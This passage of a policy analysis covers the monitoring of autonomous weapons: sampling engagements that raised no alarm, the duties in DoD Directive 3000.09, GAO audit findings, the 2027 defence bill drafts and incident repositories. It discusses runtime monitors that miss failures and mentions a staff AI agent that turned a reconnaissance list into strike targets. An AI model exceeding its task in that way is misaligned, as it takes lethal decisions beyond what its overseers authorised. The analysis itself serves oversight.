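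Counting alarms can't separate these explanations, so someone has to examine engagements that raised no alarm. If analysts review 500 of them at random, with evidence good enough to establish what each object was, and find no wrong attacks, they can rule out a wrong-attack rate above 6 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 reviews with no wrong attacks. A sample of this size is feasible for a fleet, though in war analysts may be unable to reach the evidence, such as a burnt vehicle.

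The review sample also needs to be protected from interference by people it might embarrass. If the unit chooses which engagements to send, it may leave out the doubtful ones.

### The monitoring duties in Directive 3000.09

US policy turns some of this into obligations. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapon systems, in its January 2023 text, spreads the monitoring duties over several sections:

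| When | Duty | Who carries it |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Build AI capabilities that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or deactivate if they show unintended behaviour | The department, under its AI ethical principles |
| Before fielding | Verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify and address changes in the operational environment, data inputs and use that could contribute to failures | Two under secretaries and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
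| Before fielding | Verify a demonstration that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behaviour discovered in operation | The same three officials |
| After initial operational testing | Collect system data, and test every further change to ensure that it hasn't degraded critical safety features | The programme, as the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation directs |
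| During use | Monitor for changes in the design or environment that call for more testing | The service or agency that owns the weapon, with the Pentagon's research and test offices |

Most of these duties concern monitoring a fleet over months. Only the first comes close to requiring software that monitors one drone during one flight, and even that duty describes a capability and leaves the means open. The directive sets no miss rate, false-alarm rate or detection delay, and it doesn't specify whether the monitor must be independent of the system it watches. A programme could arguably satisfy the fielding check by reviewing weather and software versions at a quarterly meeting.

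The monitoring regime's three subjects are still a useful checklist. For the drone, the first snow might change the environment, a replacement camera might change the data inputs, and a unit might change the use by starting to search towns. An on-board detector may detect the snow and the new camera. It will probably miss the change in use if the training data included towns, so the programme also has to compare flight records with the approved mission.

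When the system changes, testing has to identify any new operating state, meaning a new value of the variables that describe the system's status. For example, if an update lets the drone continue searching without a radio link, that is a new state, and the test director can order tests of the drone's behaviour in it. If the update also changes the conditions under which the drone moves between existing states, the director may require new operational testing of the whole system.

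The directive excludes unarmed platforms, so it doesn't apply to a drone that only searches and reports, even if someone attacks because of its report. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not normally cover a language-model agent used by a military staff.

Among the weapons it does cover, semi-autonomous systems and certain defensive ones are exempt from the senior review, which includes the check on the monitoring regime. How a weapon is classified therefore matters in practice, because Tan found that some weapons fielded as semi-autonomous can act autonomously. The general duty to monitor for changes still applies to the exempt systems, whichever acquisition route they take.

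The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, including its check that a monitoring regime exists. The waiver clause covers only the review requirements, not the owning service's duty to monitor, which appears elsewhere in the directive. A service that fields a system early must therefore still monitor it, although no senior official has confirmed that a monitoring regime is in place.

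### When approval reopens

A modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review before formal development, and again before fielding, if it falls outside the original approval because its algorithms, intended missions, intended environments, intended targets or expected adversary countermeasures differ substantially.

The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a retrained network with the same design might count as routine maintenance or as a new algorithm. A programme can reduce disputes over this by writing limits into the assurance case. For instance, it might repeat the staged errors after each update and require a wider review only if the miss rate for any cause moves more than two percentage points from its approved value.

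None of the five triggers covers the discovery that the approval relied on a false number. Suppose the drone and its surroundings have not changed, but the review of unflagged engagements shows that the monitor misses 60% of failures and always has. The directive requires that engineers be able to correct such a system and that people be able to switch it off, but its triggers for a new review all concern modification. The assurance case therefore has to add a trigger for this situation, which is why "a wrong attack that raised no alarm" appears in the drone's table.

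The legal scholar Jonathan Kwik has proposed repeated assessment, in which a military goes on reassessing an AI system during its use instead of relying on a single judgement beforehand. The idea suits systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict, because each round can draw on evidence that didn't exist at the last one. Applied to the drone, a monthly round could work like this:

1. Analysts collect the alarms, the operators' responses and the random sample of unflagged engagements.
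2. They recalculate the failure rate and the miss rate for each cause, with their upper limits.
3. They check every assumption in the case against the month's missions.
4. A named commander renews, narrows or suspends permission to use the drone, and records the reason.

Narrowing the system's permissions is often the useful choice. If the misses all involve camouflage netting, the commander can require a person to confirm every attack on a vehicle under netting and leave the other permissions unchanged.

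Repeating a check raises the chance of at least one false alarm. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the months are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is 46%. A commander who has already suspended the drone twice because of false alarms may ignore the third warning. The methods for detecting change over time can limit false alarms over the whole run of checks.

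Repeated assessment also can't reverse an attack. A system can meet its review schedule and still kill people in a mistaken strike during its first month. Repeated assessment supplements testing before fielding, and a programme that shortened those tests because it planned to reassess later would be using early missions to collect the evidence the tests should have provided.

### What the manuals leave to the programme

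The Pentagon's DoD Manual 5000.101 covers operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, and a separate guidebook covers the earlier developmental testing. The difference in status between the two matters because test policies require a course of action, while guidance is generally not binding, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's auditor.

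JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, applies throughout a system's life and makes named senior officers responsible for AI in their parts of the organisation.

None of the three documents sets a numerical requirement for runtime monitors. A general document could hardly set one, because a delay that is tolerable for a reconnaissance drone would be too long for a missile defence battery. But a builder can comply with all three and still install a monitor that misses most failures. The programme therefore has to set its own limits for missed failures by cause, false alarms per hour and time to alert, and name the person who receives the alert.

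The directive itself may also change. Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish version of the Bloomberg report on targeting doctrine, says that a presidential memorandum of early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapon systems. That period ended in early September, and the Pentagon had apparently published no replacement by early December. The policy may still have changed, since the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. A programme should confirm the current text with the department before relying on the 2023 wording.

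### The Government Accountability Office findings

How far programmes follow the existing guidance is a separate matter. On October 14, 2026, the Government Accountability Office published a review of ten weapons and tools that use AI for tasks such as identifying targets and processing surveillance. An NPR article, KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, describes the results. The auditors surveyed one official for each project:

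- Six said that their teams had identified risks in using the project in an operational environment.
- Four said that its requirements were not aligned with the Pentagon's responsible AI tenets.
- Three said they didn't know whether anyone would monitor it continuously after deployment.

The tenets come from a 2021 memo that encourages real-time monitoring. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the memo is not a department instruction.

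Ten is a very small sample of the more than 300 AI projects that the Pentagon is building. Even if the auditors had picked the ten at random, three out of ten would be consistent with anything from about 7% to 65% of all projects. "Don't know" is also a weaker answer than "no". Czyz said that some of the projects were at an early stage, and an official whose project is years from deployment may reasonably have no monitoring plan yet. For a weapon close to fielding, the same answer would suggest that the monitoring regime the directive calls for isn't ready.

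The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which helps teach people about the guidelines, had authority to hire ten people in 2023 and had filled three of the posts by February 2026. These figures don't depend on sampling. The report judged that the department was unlikely to fill the remaining posts. The Pentagon agreed with recommendations to address the understaffing and clarify the oversight office's responsibilities, but had done neither by October 22.

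Independent testing has also lost support. GAO reports that in May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered the operational test office to cut its civilian staff and eliminate any functions that were redundant or not required by statute. A second order, in November 2025, called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements across the department. GAO had sent its draft report to the Pentagon months before the second order, so it did not assess that order's effects. The report provides no evidence that any weapon has become less safe.

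The cuts matter for monitoring because the directive makes this office responsible for setting standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding, and much of the later retesting happens only if its director orders it. With fewer staff, the office may issue fewer such orders.

### Incident reports and the 2027 defence bill

A single unit will rarely see enough failures to recognise a pattern. If ten units each have one near miss involving netting in a year, each may treat its own as a freak event. A shared record would show that all ten had the same cause.

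The Senate Armed Services Committee proposed such a record in its draft of the annual defence bill for 2027, which it finished in June 2026. According to Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It would also write the directive's review process into law and require that covered systems:

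- allow human supervision and include a way to intervene or terminate;
- fall back to manual control through a fail-safe mechanism;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of target-selection data and logic.

The requirement for monitoring data goes further than the directive's "transparent feedback on system status", though "adequate" is about as open to interpretation. The draft makes the operational test office responsible for ensuring that systems work as anticipated in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

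The House version covers incidents more broadly. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* describes a programme to identify, track, analyse and remedy AI incidents and vulnerabilities, from development to operation. The programme could cover a fault that testers find before anyone is in danger.

A House amendment also addressed the gap for staff agents. It would extend Pentagon policy to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions on the use of force, including target development, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*. That description would cover the agent that turned a reconnaissance list into a list of strike targets.

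None of this is law. A Senate vote to begin debate failed on July 14, 2026, and although the House passed its bill on July 22, the full Senate had not taken up its own version by mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). Committee staff were negotiating a compromise. On December 2, Common Dreams' *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA* described those talks as in their final stretch. If Congress doesn't enact a bill before January 3, 2027, both versions expire and the new Congress has to start again.

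A repository of near misses can make a monitor look more reliable than it is, because alarms draw attention to the near misses it flags, while the others come to light only by chance. Suppose a repository holds 100 near misses, of which the monitor flagged 90, giving an apparent miss rate of 10%. If people notice only one in five unflagged near misses, the ten on record imply that 50 occurred, so the monitor missed 50 of 140, or 36%.

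Each incident report should state whether the monitor raised an alarm, how people discovered the event, the software version, the monitor's score and the conditions. The repository must also record the total number of engagements, because 20 incidents in 1,000 engagements and 20 in 100,000 require different responses. Even then, a rise in reports may mean that crews have become more willing to report.

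Crews have reason not to report an incident if the report could end a career or ground a system they need. Near misses are the easiest to leave out because there is no damage to explain. Automatic logging reduces the problem for events that raise an alarm, but the repository depends on people to report the rest.

### Delay as a risk

The Pentagon's leadership treats slow reviews as a security risk. KJZZ quotes a January 2026 speech at SpaceX in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called staffing and committee cycles of months and years unacceptable. He argued that the security risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

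The argument for faster approval is strongest for weapons that protect people, because a base waiting for a counter-drone system lacks that protection until the system is approved. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo meant to reform the long approval processes for these systems. GAO found that 79 major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver an initial capability.

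But the auditors don't blame testing for most of that. Programmes often start with unrealistic plans, and tests reveal the problems late, when they are expensive to fix. The auditors recommend involving testers earlier and testing in repeated cycles, which is different from reducing oversight.

Critics of the Pentagon's approach want binding limits. In *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, the Center for American Progress calls for robust guardrails in the 2027 bill to protect safety, ethics and the department's legal obligations. Senators Coons and Reed (2026), whose bill shaped the committee's draft, take a position between the Pentagon and its critics. In the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence in Defense Act of 2026*, they accept that slow fielding could give China and Russia a decisive advantage, but add that "speed must be matched with care".

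The disagreement depends partly on how long the weapon will be in use. Suppose that testing the drone's monitor for one more month would do as much harm as four wrong attacks, because troops would go without the drone. If testers find and fix the shared blind spot, they prevent 5 wrong attacks in every 1,000 engagements. At 400 engagements a month, that is two a month, which offsets the harm of the delay after two months of use. If only one such round of tests in four finds a blind spot, offsetting that harm takes eight months of use on average. The tests are therefore worth the delay for a drone that will serve for five years, but not for a weapon needed for a single month's defence.

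A programme can also reduce both harms by fielding the drone early under tight limits, such as a small search area and a person confirming each attack, and relaxing those limits as evidence accumulates. This requires people to read the monitoring records, review the engagements the monitor did not flag, and have the authority to withdraw the drone. The department is also cutting the staff who would do this work, which weakens Hegseth's case for speed.
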